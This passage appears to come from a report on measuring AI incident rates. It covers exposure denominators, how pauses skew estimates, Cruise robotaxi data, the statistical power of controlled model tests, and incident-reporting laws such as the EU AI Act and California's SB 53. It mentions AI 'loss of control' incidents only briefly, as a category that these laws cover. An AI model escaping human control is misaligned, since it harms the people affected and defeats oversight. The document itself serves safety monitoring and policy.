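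Pauses can also distort the estimated effect of regime age. They tend to come late in a regime, once the systems are capable enough to cause serious incidents, so they lower the count at high ages and could hide a rising risk. Weekly exposure figures would remove most of this distortion. The regression remains valid even though past incidents affect current exposure, as long as the offset records that exposure correctly.

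A pause that covers only the most dangerous work is harder to analyze. If a tenth of a laboratory's runs cause half its incidents and it suspends those runs, total exposure falls by 10% and incidents fall by 50%. The rate per remaining run drops by 44% although no type of run has become safer, so the analyst needs separate exposure figures for each type. Any repairs the laboratory makes during the pause need separate treatment because they lower the risk itself.

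When Cruise's robotaxis were withdrawn in October 2023, the fall in exposure showed up in California's mandatory reports but not in the AIID. In the California reports, Cruise's collisions dropped from 6–8 a month to almost none. In the AIID, the average level of vehicle incidents was slightly higher over the next six months than over the previous six, though not significantly so. Abraham and colleagues attribute this to a surge in media coverage.

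### Denominators that could support a test

A good denominator should count opportunities for harm in a unit that means the same thing over time. Vehicle miles do this fairly well, but agent runs are less consistent because companies give agents longer tasks and wider permissions over time. If the average run becomes twice as long and the risk per hour stays constant, the risk per run doubles. Agents can therefore seem to become more dangerous as a regime ages if the analyst divides incidents by runs, but not if the analyst divides by hours.

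Controlled tests give the most accurate count of exposure. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that evaluates frontier models, has a sample of 122 runs. Because every run was monitored, the probability that an incident is reported should be close to 1, but the sample is small. If half the runs used an older model and half a newer one, a comparison would have 80% power to detect a rise in the share of runs with an incident from 10% to about 30%. Detecting a rise from 10% to 20% with the same power would take about 400 runs. If none of the 122 runs had an incident, the true rate could still be as high as 2.5%. Repeating the same tasks on each new model would produce a usable series, though incident rates in tests may differ from those in ordinary use.

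Where only rough estimates of harm and exposure exist, Mengesha and colleagues recommend comparing two periods and giving each estimate an uncertainty factor. Suppose the harm in each year is known to within a factor of three and the exposure to within a factor of two, with 95% confidence and independent errors. The change in harm per use is then uncertain by a factor of

$$\exp\sqrt{2(\ln 3)^2 + 2(\ln 2)^2} \approx 6.3.$$

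The measured rate would have to rise more than sixfold before the interval ruled out no change. Trends too uncertain to tell apart count as "unclassifiable", which is more useful than a false alarm.

#### What the law requires

Mandatory reporting could raise the reporting probability and keep it stable. These are some of the main rules, the first two as Sidhu and colleagues describe them:

| Rule | What companies must report | Deadline |
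|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 73 | Deaths, serious harm to health, property or the environment, serious disruption of critical infrastructure, and breaches of fundamental rights | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm |
| California's SB 53, for frontier models | "Critical safety incidents", including a loss of control that causes death or injury | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk to life |
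| California's vehicle-testing rules | Collisions and autonomous miles | 10 days for collisions, yearly for miles |

Only the vehicle rules in this table provide a denominator, and the others may also produce few usable numerators. *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (The National Law Review, 2026) reports that the EU has postponed its duties for high-risk systems to December 2027 and August 2028, so Article 73 may yield little data before then. SB 53 sets a high threshold for reporting, according to CalMatters' *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026), and advocates of stricter rules want a lower one that would cover more incidents like the recent hackings. Mengesha and colleagues write that the Californian law does not require public disclosure, and neither does New York's similar RAISE Act, which takes effect in 2027. Illinois has also passed a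 frontier-AI law that covers incident reporting, according to AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026).

Companies can report only what they detect. Sidhu and colleagues cite a study of generative-AI cloud services in which people, rather than automated monitors, reported 38.3% of the incidents. Better monitoring would therefore raise the number of reported incidents even if the law stayed the same.

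Reporting laws are also changing. In September 2026, Governor Gavin Newsom ordered Californian agencies to recommend how to extend reporting to a range of loss-of-control incidents, and the recommendations published in November would expand it. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026) argues that California needs to ensure that the government receives enough information on serious incidents. Data on autonomous vehicles will change too, because a new Californian law expands what manufacturers must report from July 2028, according to Legal 500's *California Enacts New Emergency Response Requirements For Autonomous Vehicle Manufacturers* (2026).

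A wider definition helps oversight but creates a jump in the series. If California starts to collect reports of breaches that injure nobody, the number of reports will rise when the rule takes effect, whatever happens to the risk. An analyst could fit separate levels in the regression before and after that date, but with few incidents on either side, this would leave much less information about the effect of the regime's age. It would be more informative for the state to mark which new reports would have qualified under the old definition, because the analyst could then continue the old series alongside the new one.
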